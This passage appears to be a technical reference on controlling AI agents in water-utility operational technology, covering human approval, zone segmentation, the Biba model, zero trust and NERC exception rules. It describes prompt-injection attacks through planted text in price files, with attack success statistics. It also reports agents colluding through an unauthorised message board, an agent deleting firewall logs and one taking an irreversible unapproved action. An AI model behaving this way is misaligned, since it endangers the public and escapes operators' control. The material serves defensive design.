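Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners makes two recommendations about write access. The first is to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the decision), for reasons of safety and delay. The agencies warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The second recommendation is to use safety thresholds or independent sensors that bring a person in if AI changes the control logic itself (the program inside a PLC, as opposed to a setpoint).

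The guidance recommends limiting such control, not banning it, so a controller like the one at Yokkaichi is compatible with it. The utility's 11 pm pressure change is a borderline case. People chose the range and the flow rule, but nobody reviewed the change before it took effect. A strict reader of the guidance would call that active control without a human in the loop. By contrast, Pakala and Diedrich report that NAMUR's NE 178 calls for efforts to automate acceptance and keep people out of that step. The two positions are easier to reconcile if the automatic step is a fixed rule that engineers can test, because the AI then does not approve its own request.

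CISA's other recommendation is firmer: language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because they can produce plausible but false answers. In the guidance, safety means physical safety. The lowest pressure the town can tolerate is a safety decision, since homes and hydrants depend on it, and the utility's engineers made that decision when they set the range. An agent that chooses 4.8 over 4.7 bar within that range is not making a safety decision. It would come close to making one if it suggested a wider range and a busy engineer copied the numbers into the checking program. The agent should therefore have no write access to the limits or to the safety shutdown zone (S), and any change to the limits should go through the same review that produced them.

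### What a person's approval adds

A person's approval is useful only if it comes in time. In Le and Stadler's model, an attacker has to find the machines, scan one, break into it, study how it controls the tanks and then tamper with them. At one action every 30 seconds, this takes at least two and a half minutes, so an operator who needs ten minutes to look into an alert would be too late. The 30-second pace is an assumption, not a measurement of real attackers, but the example shows why defenders want automatic responses. For the nightly pressure change, a ten-minute wait would make almost no difference to the utility.

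The number of requests matters too. At Yokkaichi, one review every 15 minutes would come to 96 a day, or about 17,500 over the six months in which operators approved the controller's recommendations. The operators were already making adjustments that often, but for only one column. If the utility's agent looked after 12 pumps and made a request for each every 15 minutes, an operator would receive 48 an hour. Spending one minute on each would leave 12 minutes of every hour for everything else in the control room. Control Global does not report how many recommendations the ENEOS operators turned down, a figure that would help to show whether the review caught mistakes or mainly built trust.

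Operators may also start approving proposals without checking them, which is the over-reliance that CISA warns about. The same guidance argues that human oversight helps to catch AI errors and keeps staff trained for emergencies. Both points are judgments, with no measurements behind them. The utility could measure how well its operators catch errors by occasionally adding a wrong proposal to the queue, such as a pressure cut during high flow. The test is safe because the program repeats its checks after approval and would block the change. If operators approved 8 of 20 such proposals, their review would be catching only 60% of the planted errors.

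Operators also have reasons to want less approval work. Yokogawa reports that the ENEOS controller removed the need for manual inputs, which reduced workload and stress and helped prevent human error. Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials described the retirement of experienced staff as a severe challenge for the industry. Approving every valve movement would bring back much of the work that the controller took over. The case for less approval is strongest when adjustments are small, frequent and easy to reverse, and when engineers can simulate the process well.

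Speed alone is a weaker reason to use an AI agent, because the PLC and the safety system already act automatically when a response is needed within seconds. If engineers can specify the condition in advance, a fixed rule is faster than an agent and easier to test. Intrusion response is harder to cover with fixed rules because the defender has to infer the intruder's progress.

The ENEOS sequence suggests how the utility could reduce approval over time. Operators would confirm every pressure change through a summer and a winter. If the record was good, a rule could then allow values between 4.6 and 5.2 bar without confirmation, and operators would still approve the rest. ENEOS kept the same control model after its review, but the supplier of a language model can replace it overnight. The utility would therefore have to fix the model version in its contract or repeat the review whenever the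 model changed.

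## What one agent with access to several zones does to containment

The program that checks the utility's pressure agent tests one request at a time. It can confirm that 4.8 bar is an acceptable setpoint, but it has no information about what led the agent to propose it. The agent may have read prices in one zone, reservoir levels in another and chlorine readings in a third. The engineers separated those zones so that an intruder in one would have to break through several defences to reach the others. An agent with access to all three can let an intruder reach them through fewer defences.

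### Counting the paths

The utility has six zones: business (B), the DMZ (D), plant operations (O), treatment control (T), pumping control (P) and safety shutdown (S). A diagram can show each zone as a point, with an arrow from one zone to another wherever the rules let the first influence the second. The existing conduits make nine arrows, two for each of the four two-way conduits (B–D, D–O, O–T and O–P) and one for the status link from S to T.

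Now add an agent that reads in a set of zones R and writes in a set of zones W. Anything it reads might affect anything it writes, so it can carry influence from every zone in R to every zone in W. A pair that starts and ends in the same zone crosses no boundary and drops out. If |R| is the number of zones in R, and R ∩ W is the zones in both sets, then:

arrows between different zones = |R| × |W| − |R ∩ W|

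An agent with full read and write access to k zones can carry data along k(k − 1) routes from one zone to another, counting each direction separately. This count is an illustration made for this reference, not an established measure of risk, though researchers do analyse industrial networks as graphs. *BRIDG-ICS* (2025) models an intruder who controls a badly configured message server in the DMZ. The intruder could reach nine PLCs, or seven after the researchers added controls to the model.

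| Agent's access | Arrows | Already present | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads B, O, T and P, writes P | 4 × 1 − 1 = 3 | O→P | B→P, T→P |
| Reads B, O, T and P, writes P and T | 4 × 2 − 2 = 6 | O→P, O→T | B→P, T→P, B→T, P→T |
| Reads and writes B, O, T and P | 4 × 3 = 12 | O→P, P→O, O→T, T→O | The other eight |

Four zones is a realistic number. The industrial testbed in *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) has four, each connected through a single conduit with firewalls. An agent with full access to all four would create 12 one-way paths between them, one in each direction for every pair of zones.

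The new arrows mostly shorten routes that already existed. An intruder in B could try to reach P without the agent by taking over a machine in D, then one in O, and then getting a command past the last firewall. That route crosses three conduits, while the route through the agent takes one step. If the intruder has an independent one in ten chance of getting through each conduit, the old route works once in 1,000 attempts. If the agent obeys a planted instruction once in 100 attempts, the new route is ten times as likely to work, ignoring any checks on the agent's writes.

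The safety zone (S) is different because no other zone can currently influence it. An agent that reads B, O, T and P and writes to S would open four routes into S, which now has none. This would be a significant change however well the agent usually behaved.

### Why the firewalls let it through

As with the tampered price feed described earlier, the firewall rules permit every connection the agent uses. If someone hides an instruction in a supplier's price file, the firewalls pass what looks like an ordinary file going in and a valid setpoint request coming out. The file leads to the request through processing inside the agent, which the firewall logs don't record. An engineer could match the log entries by time, but they would look much the same on a day when the agent was responding to cheap electricity.

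An ordinary scheduling program also turns prices from B into commands in P, and the formula gives it the same arrows. Engineers can accept that program because it treats a price as a number, whatever else the file contains, whereas a language model may follow instructions in any text it reads.

### Trust falls to the level of the worst input

The Biba integrity model, which Kenneth Biba developed for US military computers in the 1970s, gives every program and every piece of data a level of trustworthiness. In one version, a program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and no program may write to anything above its current level. A program is therefore no more trustworthy than its least trusted input:

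new level = the lower of the program's old level and the level of the data it reads

Suppose the utility ranks B lowest, then D, then O, with T and P above them and S at the top. An agent that starts at P's level and reads a price file from B drops to B's level and can no longer write to P. Its level never rises during a session, so the agent can lose write access it needs for its job. Restarting it with an empty memory would restore its level, but if its memory carried over, the untrusted text would too.

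Real plants already break the strict rule. O sends schedules to P even though O ranks lower, which is acceptable only if something trustworthy checks the schedule on the way. Security researchers call this check an endorsement, and the utility's checking program performs one when it accepts a setpoint.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) apply Biba's model to AI agents in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They treat the developer's instructions and the user's words as trusted, and everything else as untrusted, including web pages, tool results and messages from other agents. They note that trusting the user's words can be a mistake, for example when someone tricks the user into pasting in an outsider's text.

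The strictness comes from how language models work. A database can keep a command separate from its data because the command has a fixed grammar and the data fills marked slots. A language model has no such separation, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's NCSC. The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and planted and genuine orders arrive in the same stream. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can trick it into misusing. The post recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came from a discussion between two developers. A contractor has no right to change the pumps, so an agent should not have that right while it is reading the contractor's report.

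### How often agents follow planted instructions

Measured attack success rates vary widely with the model, the attacker and the number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Attempts to extract confidential data succeeded 29.8% of the time when participants planted the instruction in outside material, and 7.8% when they typed it to the agent directly. Given ten tries, attackers could produce nearly every type of forbidden behaviour in most of the models.

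*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports lower success rates from a later competition with 272,000 attempts, ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models. Attackers also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack, so an operator who reads only the agent's summary could miss a successful one.

Newer models have generally improved against known attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, planted instructions succeeded about 3% to 4% of the time against the GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, and OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. The success rate was 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% for 15 attempts, compared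 with 9.2% for 15 attempts against the best model from another developer.

Attackers who adapt to their target do much better. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 38 scenarios against Fable 5.1, and in 36 with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. All the successes without those safeguards came from requests that a safety filter had passed to an older model, so for a plant owner the result can depend on which model the supplier actually runs. Similarly, OpenAI's attack model, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

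Progress is also uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, reports an average success rate of 19.6% and a higher rate for GPT-5 than for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Some published rates may be too high. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) reports two rates for the same runs. The rate was 21.7% when every use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as a success, but 1.2% when the agent also had to use it in the way the attacker wanted.

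Even a low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. Fable 5.1 failed in four of the 5,471 Gray Swan tests that it answered itself. At that rate, an attacker who planted one instruction in the maintenance records every day would have about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in a year, assuming that the attempts were independent and nobody noticed. The tests covered coding, software tools and computer screens, so the figure doesn't predict the risk at a pumping station, but the utility should still assume that the agent will sometimes obey planted instructions.

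Filtering out suspicious text can also keep an agent from doing its job. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which the filter PromptGuard discarded every document it flagged. It blocked most attacks, but the small model it protected completed the user's real task only about 16% of the time. If such a filter discarded a pump agent's price file whenever someone tampered with the file, an attacker could easily disable the agent.

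### Splitting the agent

Another approach is to reduce what one agent can join. The table compares several designs in which agents may change only the pumps. Zones B, O, T and P form six pairs, and the last column shows how many of them the agent that controls the pumps can compare.

| Design | Arrows | Pairs it can compare |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reads all four zones and writes P | 3 | 6 |
| One agent per zone, no messages | 0 | 0 |
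| One agent per zone, free-text messages to the agent in P | 3 | 6, through summaries |
| One agent per zone, only prices and reservoir level sent to P, in a fixed format | 2 | 3, numbers only |
| An agent that reads O and P and writes P, plus a separate reader that cannot write or send it messages | 1 | 1 |

Using a separate agent for each zone removes every arrow, but also most of the benefit. The agent in zone P can detect a failing motor, but it has no access to the price of electricity or the reservoir level, so it can't schedule pumping for when electricity is cheap.

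Free-text messages between the agents solve that problem but also restore the path. The agent in B reads a planted instruction and includes it in its summary, and the agent in P reads the summary and follows the instruction. If all four agents could write in their own zones and message each other, they would have 12 arrows, four times as many as the single agent.

The instruction does have to get past two agents. If each independently obeyed once in 100 attempts, both would obey once in 10,000. But agents built on the same model probably share its weaknesses, and attacks from the 2025 competition also worked on models that had not taken part. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately can also miss what the agents can do together. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) describes company agents that pass tasks to another agent with its own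 credentials and get back results that their own permissions would not allow.

Agents may also find a channel that nobody planned. The same article reports an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an OpenAI test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the utility, a comment field in the historian could become such a channel. If the agent in T can write comments and the agent in P can read them, the arrow from T to P is back, even though the engineers never set up messaging.

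Fixed-format messages also restore the path, but little can travel along it. Suppose the agent in B may send only 24 numbers between 0 and 500, one price for each hour, and a simple program rejects anything else. The message has no room for an instruction, but it can still contain a false price. If the message is an hourly on-or-off schedule for one pump for a day, there are 2²⁴ possible schedules, or about 16.8 million. Engineers could run every schedule through a simulation of the reservoir and find the worst result before they switched the agent on, which they couldn't do with free text.

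*APPA* (2026), a security design for agents, uses the same division of trust. When it combines two streams of data, the result takes the lower of their trust levels, as in Biba's model. The language model cannot raise that level, but the design's trusted part includes format checkers and other registered programs that convert data. Even a missing answer can carry information, because an attacker might cause a failure as a signal. In *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agents with long-term memory, the program that reads untrusted records therefore returns the same reply whether it finds nothing or fails.

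A fixed format leaves out the kind of detail that made a language model attractive. A mechanic's note that a bearing sounds rough only when the tank is low doesn't fit in a price list. If the utility limited the agent in B to choosing one of 20 fault codes, a manipulated agent could do no worse than pick the wrong code, but the remark about the tank, which might explain the fault, would be lost.

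The last design separates reading untrusted data from writing. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an early version by the developer Simon Willison, in which one model has tools but never sees untrusted data, and another reads untrusted data but has no tools. At the utility, the writing agent would see only measurements from O and P, while the reading agent could compare all four zones and report to the operators. The writing agent would carry data only along the O→P arrow, which already existed, but it would not know the price of electricity.

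Any way of getting the price to the writing agent reopens the path to some degree. The reading agent could send it in a fixed format, or an operator could confirm it. *PerMIT* allows a value from an untrusted source to trigger a sensitive action only after the user approves that exact value. It also acknowledges that displayed text can influence what a person types next, which the system then treats as trusted. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) requires at least two independent sources to agree before raising the trust level of data. The utility could compare its supplier's prices with those of the electricity exchange and keep the normal schedule if they differed, although this check would add little if both feeds copied from the same source.

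Separation reduces the completion of ordinary office tasks less than one might expect. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for CaMeL, a system that tags each value with its origin and checks the tags before a tool acts. It completed 77% of tasks under attack with no successful injections of the kinds it covers, while an undefended agent completed 84%. It also processed nearly three times as much text. Those attacks came from a fixed list, and the researchers warn that earlier defences looked equally strong until attackers targeted them. In their own test, another system, Progent, cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better. They tested one small model with a single handmade attack, so stronger attackers may still get past Progent.

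### When the count overstates the danger

The formula gives every arrow the same weight. The pressure agent's arrow from B to P ends at a checking program that accepts one setpoint within fixed limits. If the program accepts only values in steps of 0.1 bar from 4.6 to 5.2 without an operator's approval, an attacker in B can choose among seven values, all of which the engineers have considered. An engineer's remote session from O to P is also one arrow, but someone who hijacked it might rewrite the PLC's program. The utility would reduce its risk more by closing that session after use than by removing the agent.

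Where an arrow starts also matters. Staff in B receive email from strangers, so B→P is a plausible route for a planted instruction. T→P is a much less plausible route if the agent receives only numeric chlorine readings from T. An intruder would first have to control T, and could then do more harm there than by slowing a pump.

The count can also be too low if the utility assesses its agents one at a time. Suppose one agent reads supplier reports in B and writes summaries to the historian in O, while the pressure agent reads the historian and writes to P. Neither agent connects B to P on its own, but together they create a two-step route. Engineers have to put all the agents on one drawing to find it, and check the drawing again whenever an agent gets a new tool.

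## Controlling agents by identity instead of network location

The firewall between plant operations (O) and pumping control (P) identifies the agent's server by its network address, so any other program on that server, including malware, gets the same access. Zero trust, mentioned earlier, instead evaluates each request by who is asking, what they want to do, and the state of the requester and the system. A request from inside the plant gets the same scrutiny as one from the internet, because an intruder may already be inside. NIST published its zero trust architecture in August 2020, according to the US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer*.

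### One request, from identity to revocation

At 11 pm the utility's pressure agent again proposes lowering the pump's setpoint from 5.0 to 4.8 bar. Under zero trust, the request might go through these steps.

| Step | What happens at the utility |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's server uses a private key to prove that it is the pressure agent, which has its own entry in a register of approved agents |
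| Credential | An issuing service gives it a token that lasts five minutes and covers one task, proposing a setpoint for this pump |
| Decision | A policy program checks the register, the token, the approved model version and whether the pump is under maintenance |
| Enforcement | A gateway in front of the checking program forwards this one request, then closes the connection |
| Log | The gateway records the agent, the token, the request and the decision on a server where the agent cannot write |
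| Revocation | An operator removes the agent from the register, and the policy program refuses its next request |

The policy program decides whether the agent may propose a setpoint, and the checking program described earlier still decides whether 4.8 bar is acceptable.

A thief who copies the token can use it for one task and at most five minutes, while a stolen password that the utility changes once a year could work for months. But an intruder who controls the agent's server can use its private key to request new tokens until someone removes the agent from the register. The gateway could also add the token itself, so that the language model never sees it and can't reveal it in response to a prompt injection. Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate recommended the same approach for contractors' passwords in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*.

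Revocation works quickly only if the policy program evaluates every request. If the gateway caches an approval for an hour, the agent can keep its access for up to an hour after the operator revokes it. Revocation also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The pump stays at 4.8 bar until the agent misses its ten-minute renewal and the checking program restores 5.0 bar.

### Two guides from 2026

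The US government has published several documents on zero trust for OT. The Pentagon's November 2025 guidance lists 105 activities, 84 of which are part of the minimum target, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*. The NSA followed in October 2026 with advice mainly for defence systems. It warned that adding AI to OT creates new opportunities for attack, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

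The fullest advice for plant owners is *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA published in April with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. It doesn't discuss AI, and the "agents" it mentions are monitoring programs. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. That guidance, published in May, covers AI agents but concentrates on IT.

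| Subject | April guide on OT | May guidance on AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Grant privileged access only when someone needs it and for a limited time, and set read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC | Limit each agent to what its task requires and never give it broad access to critical systems |
| Agent identity | No rules for AI agents, but keep IT and OT identity systems apart | Give each agent its own keys, and refuse any agent missing from a trusted register |
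| Linked agents | Not covered | Authenticate all calls between agents, record who delegated what, and make delegations expire |
| Reversibility | Back up the full system before and after each configuration change | Be able to return to a known good version, and require a person's approval where errors are costly or hard to reverse |

The rules on linked agents address a weakness that a list of permissions may not reveal. In an example from ASD's ACSC, other agents come to trust whatever a procurement agent produces. An attacker takes over a minor tool in that agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. If the utility's price-reading agent asks the pressure agent to adjust the pumps, the log should name both agents, and the policy program could allow only actions that both are permitted to take. The request would then fail because the price-reading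 agent isn't permitted to adjust pumps.

The two guides are harder to combine when old software has only one operator account. The April guide accepts that some plants share accounts, but an agent that logs in as "operator" has no identity of its own in the log. A gateway could hold the shared password, log in for the agent and record the agent's name separately. CISA recommends similar vaults for storing and changing privileged passwords, as well as emergency accounts that let staff in when the normal checks fail. The utility should keep the passwords for those accounts where no agent can read them, because an agent with one could skip every step in the first table.

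The May guidance also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The utility could argue that a pressure change is low-risk because the agent's limits are narrow, but homes and fire hydrants depend on that pressure. On a strict reading, the agent should only give advice. For governance in OT, the guidance refers owners to the December 2025 principles, which leave more room for AI control with a person involved.

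### Controllers that cannot check a credential

Modbus has no authentication, so the pump's PLC cannot read the agent's token. Identity checks therefore end at the checking program in P, and protection beyond it again depends on which machines are on the network.

CISA's *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, published in February 2026, examines why such equipment remains common, based on interviews with owners and operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy, and food and agriculture sectors. Versions of industrial protocols that authenticate messages have existed since the early 2000s, including one for Modbus. But upgrading a component to use them can cost as much as the original component, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Operators often preferred segmentation and monitoring because their costs were more predictable.

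The cheaper alternative is to "wrap" the old protocol by putting a gateway in front of the device to authenticate traffic on its behalf. At the pumping station, the gateway could sit in the same locked cabinet as the PLC. Anyone who gained access to the short cable between them could still send commands, but the cable is a much smaller area to protect than the whole of P.

Many of the operators CISA interviewed assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything. Signing a message without encryption shows who sent it and whether anyone has altered it, but leaves the content readable, so monitoring tools can still inspect the traffic. CISA recommends signing OT messages broadly and encrypting where the content is sensitive, such as passwords.

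Signing also takes time, and some messages have tight deadlines. IEC 61850, a standard for communication in substations, allows certain protection messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end. If an old relay needed 2 milliseconds to sign a message and the receiver needed 2 more to verify it, those steps alone would exceed the limit. In a 2021 paper, the OT security company Dragos questioned whether applying cryptography generally in energy systems "does more harm than it does good". Its concern is reasonable for relays but matters little for the pressure agent, which waits at least 15 minutes between changes. The utility can check the agent's identity thoroughly without requiring the same checks for every device.

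Expired certificates are a problem even for slow commands. A certificate ties a key to a named device or program and is valid only until a set date. A utility with 200 devices on one-year certificates would renew about four a week. In many companies, the operators look after the devices and the security team looks after the certificates, so neither team may renew a certificate in time.

Suppose the utility has put the PLC behind a gateway, and the checking program's certificate expires at midnight while the setpoint is 4.6 bar. When the fire brigade opens the hydrants at 2 am, the checking program orders a return to 5.0 bar, but the gateway rejects the command because the certificate has expired. CISA considers signatures safer than full encryption in such cases, because signed messages stay readable and communication can continue after a certificate expires. That holds only if the receiver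 still acts on a message whose certificate has expired.

Some operators told CISA they might ignore expiry dates at first and enforce them later. According to buying advice on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, certificates should "fail loudly" but let critical processes continue. The utility could apply this by having the gateway raise an alarm when a certificate expires and accept only the command to return to 5.0 bar. An attacker with the old key could then only restore the normal pressure, and the agent's new proposals would wait until the certificate was renewed.

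### Whether identity checks can replace zones

Some suppliers now promote identity as the basis for controlling access. Help Net Security's *AppGate delivers identity-based ZTNA for secure access across OT systems* (2026) describes a product that checks each user before opening a connection to a specific system and hides all other systems. AppGate argues that a virtual private network (VPN), the usual encrypted link for remote staff, often opens far more of the plant than the user needs. AppGate has a commercial interest in this criticism, but it is fair. It applies even more to an agent whose model runs in a supplier's data centre, because the network address reveals little about which agent is connecting or why.

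Identity also allows finer distinctions than a zone boundary. A firewall that checks addresses can't distinguish two agents on one server in O, but the agents can have different keys and permissions. NERC's revised standards allow such designs. In its order, FERC describes the changes as adjusting perimeter language "to accommodate other security models".

Replacing zones altogether would be a mistake in most existing plants, both because of the PLC and because intruders can compromise the identity system. CISA describes how intruders such as the Chinese group Volt Typhoon steal credentials from Active Directory, the Microsoft software many companies use to manage accounts. Accounts shared between IT and OT can then let them into the control network. If the utility's office directory also issued the agent's identity, an intruder who controlled the directory could create a new "pressure agent"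 with valid credentials. A one-way gateway would still block that intruder's commands, since it doesn't depend on identity.

An identity system can also fail without an attack. If the policy program runs in the business zone and the link to P breaks, the agent loses its access and the pump returns to normal. An operator who also loses access may be unable to deal with a burst main. Justin Chin of Ping Identity, at the event MeriTalk covered, recommended registering contractors locally in advance so they can still log in when a site is disconnected. The utility would need to do the same for its operators and run a policy program inside the plant.

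CISA's April guide treats segmentation as a foundation that often serves as the main line of defence. Microsegmentation adds another layer by drawing boundaries around single assets, users or protocols. The guide also warns that careless rules and misconfigured equipment can undermine segmentation, and advises owners not to buy systems that rely on isolation alone. Former ISA president Scott Reynolds told Food Engineering that zones and conduits already align with zero trust. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* notes that ISA published a paper in August 2024 mapping IEC 62443 to zero trust outcomes. AppGate also advertises its product as supporting IEC 62443.

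The evidence therefore favours identity checks inside network zones, at least while plants contain controllers that cannot authenticate anyone. A new plant where every device could verify signatures might need fewer network boundaries, but it would still need some to contain a failure of the identity system. It would also need separate administrators for the boundaries and the identity system, so that one stolen account could not give access to both.

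### An agent with valid credentials and bad instructions

If an attacker plants a line in a price file that misleads the pressure agent, the agent still gets a valid token, and the log accurately records a legitimate agent making a permitted request. ASD's ACSC warns that such logs can delay the discovery of an attack because they look normal.

The policy program can catch some cases if it also considers who instructed the agent. In another example from the May guidance, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A policy that required both the employee and the agent to have the right to delete logs would have prevented this. The price file case is harder to catch because the instruction came from text rather than from a user whose rights the program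 could check.

What the agent has read could also count as part of its state. A gateway could record every source the agent opens, and the policy program could refuse it a token for controlling pumps once it had read free text from the business zone. This would use credentials to enforce the Biba rule described earlier, and would make the agent less useful in the same way. ASD's ACSC recommends that agents themselves consider how far to trust their sources, but an agent already misled by a planted instruction is a poor judge of it, so the gateway should be outside the agent's control.

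An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. In August 2026, ASD's ACSC (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while carrying out a user's request. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A stricter identity check would not have addressed the fault, because the agent was working on its own user's task.

Reversibility is harder to judge in a plant than in an office, because a command may be easy to reverse when its effect is not. If the scheduling agent wrongly stops the pumps, an operator can restart them in seconds. But if the 2,000-cubic-metre reservoir has dropped from 80% to 20% by then, refilling it to 80% takes 15 hours, with the pumps delivering 200 cubic metres an hour and the town using 120. The utility should base its approval rules on this recovery time.

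Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* argues that owners should test their defences against an attacker who has taken over an authorised route. To do this, the utility would give a tester the agent's real key and register entry on a replica of the plant, and the tester would try to empty the reservoir using only requests that the policy program approves.

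## How the rules allow exceptions

A tester who holds the agent's real key uses access that someone at the utility approved. Owners can approve such access by recording an exception to a segmentation rule, by accepting the extra risk, or by deciding that the rule permits the connection. The choice affects who reviews the decision, whether the owner must add another safeguard, and whether anyone outside the company learns of it.

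### Risk acceptance under IEC 62443

The water utility tolerates a risk score (likelihood times consequence) of up to 3. Suppose it wants to give the pressure agent write access for a three-month trial before the checking program is ready. The engineers rate both the likelihood and the consequence of misuse at 2, for a score of 4.

Under IEC 62443, the managers can add a compensating countermeasure, such as having an operator confirm each setpoint, which might lower the likelihood to 1 and the score to 2. They can also accept the score of 4 for this one connection. They could instead raise the tolerable level to 4 for the whole plant, but that would make every other risk with that score tolerable too, including the supplier's stolen password from the earlier assessment of the pumping zone (P), which the engineers considered too dangerous with only an ordinary firewall as protection.

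The managers who sign the risk acceptance are responsible for the process, so their budget may benefit when the agent saves electricity. A three-month trial can show them that the agent picks good pressures, but if nobody attacks it in that time, they learn almost nothing about how it behaves under attack. To keep the trial from continuing without a new decision, the utility could record who accepted the risk and set both the acceptance and the firewall rule to expire on the trial's last day.

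### Technical feasibility exceptions

A power company can apply for a technical feasibility exception, which lets it meet certain CIP requirements by other means, but it can't simply accept the risk of breaking a requirement. FERC established these exceptions in Order No. 706 in 2008 so that companies would not have to scrap long-lived equipment that could not technically comply with the first CIP standards.

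The phrase "where technically feasible" appears in nine requirements of the current standards. NERC's rules list six circumstances in which a company may apply for an exception. The application must justify the exception, describe a substitute protection that provides at least comparable security, and include a plan for eventually ending the exception.

Exceptions typically involve minor devices. A standards review forum at the Midwest Reliability Organization, one of NERC's regional bodies, cited satellite clocks and the panels that control door locks. The forum and the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), a utility trade association, complained that a company must seek approval again when it adds another panel of the same kind, even if the substitute protection is identical. The grid operator MISO called the process lengthy.

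### NERC's proposal and FERC's objection

In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to replace the old phrase with "per system capability" in all nine requirements that used it, and to add the new phrase to six requirements that had no exception before. Under NERC's reading, a company doesn't have to meet a requirement if it can show that a system is incapable of the required action. NERC's example was a "black box" device with few settings. The company would choose an equally effective substitute without needing approval. FERC's September 2025 proposal in the Federal Register noted that the company would keep its documents in case an auditor asked for them.

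FERC objected that companies would grant themselves exceptions without reporting them, so NERC and FERC would not know how many exceptions existed, or why, apart from those an auditor found. FERC also pointed out that the duty to provide a substitute appeared only in NERC's petition and comments, not in the standards, the glossary or the rules of procedure.

Seven organisations commented, and several argued that companies still need exceptions. Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency, warned that forcing a new security control onto an old system could stop the system from working with others. EEI argued that waiting for approval delays security improvements and that some new equipment can't meet every requirement either. NERC maintained that the phrase "does not act like an exception", since the company must still achieve the security objective. EEI and the Midwest forum thought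 audits and spot checks would provide enough oversight.

The commenters disagreed about whether companies would use the phrase more often. NERC, MISO and the Midwest forum expected no increase, and NERC pointed out that the number of exceptions had been stable for years. EEI expected companies to need more exceptions as standards require advanced security functions that equipment such as protective relays may lack. This disagreement strengthens FERC's case for reporting, because neither side could settle it without a count of exceptions.

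### What FERC ordered

On 19 March 2026, FERC approved the new phrase. It agreed that companies still need exceptions and that the approval process can delay security measures. But it did not accept audits as the only check, and it directed NERC to develop a program with three elements.

| Element | What it must contain | When |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | When a company may use the exception, what it must document, and its duty to provide substitute protection | In time for early adoption |
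| Mandatory reports from companies | The requirement concerned, the reason for the exception, and the substitute, with less detail allowed for older exceptions | In time for early adoption |
| Annual report to FERC | Anonymous totals, nationally and by region, with the requirements, new types of equipment and types of substitute involved | First due 12 months after the standards become mandatory, so July 2029 |

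NERC may put the criteria in its rules of procedure, in guidance or in the standards themselves. FERC did not require NERC to approve each exception, so a company can start using one before anyone outside has reviewed it. A company that adopts the standards early, in January 2027, could use exceptions for two and a half years before FERC receives the first national totals. Meanwhile, NERC or the regional organisation would have the company's own report. After three annual reports, FERC may reconsider how often it needs them.

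### Whether the criteria are ready

NERC's implementation plan sets the first early-adoption date as 1 January 2027. The order describes that date as six months after the rule's effective date. That would be 26 November 2026, leaving NERC about five weeks less to finish the criteria.

ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) reported that NERC had posted updated audit worksheets for the 11 revised standards. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026) announced sessions on the revisions, with "per system capability" reporting on the agenda. Companies had until 5 October to send in questions, and NERC scheduled a webinar for 7 December and private meetings with individual companies over the following four days. Neither letter mentions finished criteria for what counts as an incapable system, and the sessions leave less than four weeks before the January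 date. Unless NERC has published the criteria by then, an early adopter would have to judge for itself and risk an auditor disagreeing later.

### Whether the wording would admit an agent

"Per system capability" applies when a system can't do what a requirement specifies. The concern with an agent is usually the opposite, that it can do more than its owner wants. In NERC's CIP-005-8, the phrase qualifies all of requirement R2, on remote access. It also qualifies two parts of R1, on access to the interfaces that configure shared hardware and on authenticating dial-up connections. It does not qualify part 1.2, which limits traffic through the perimeter.

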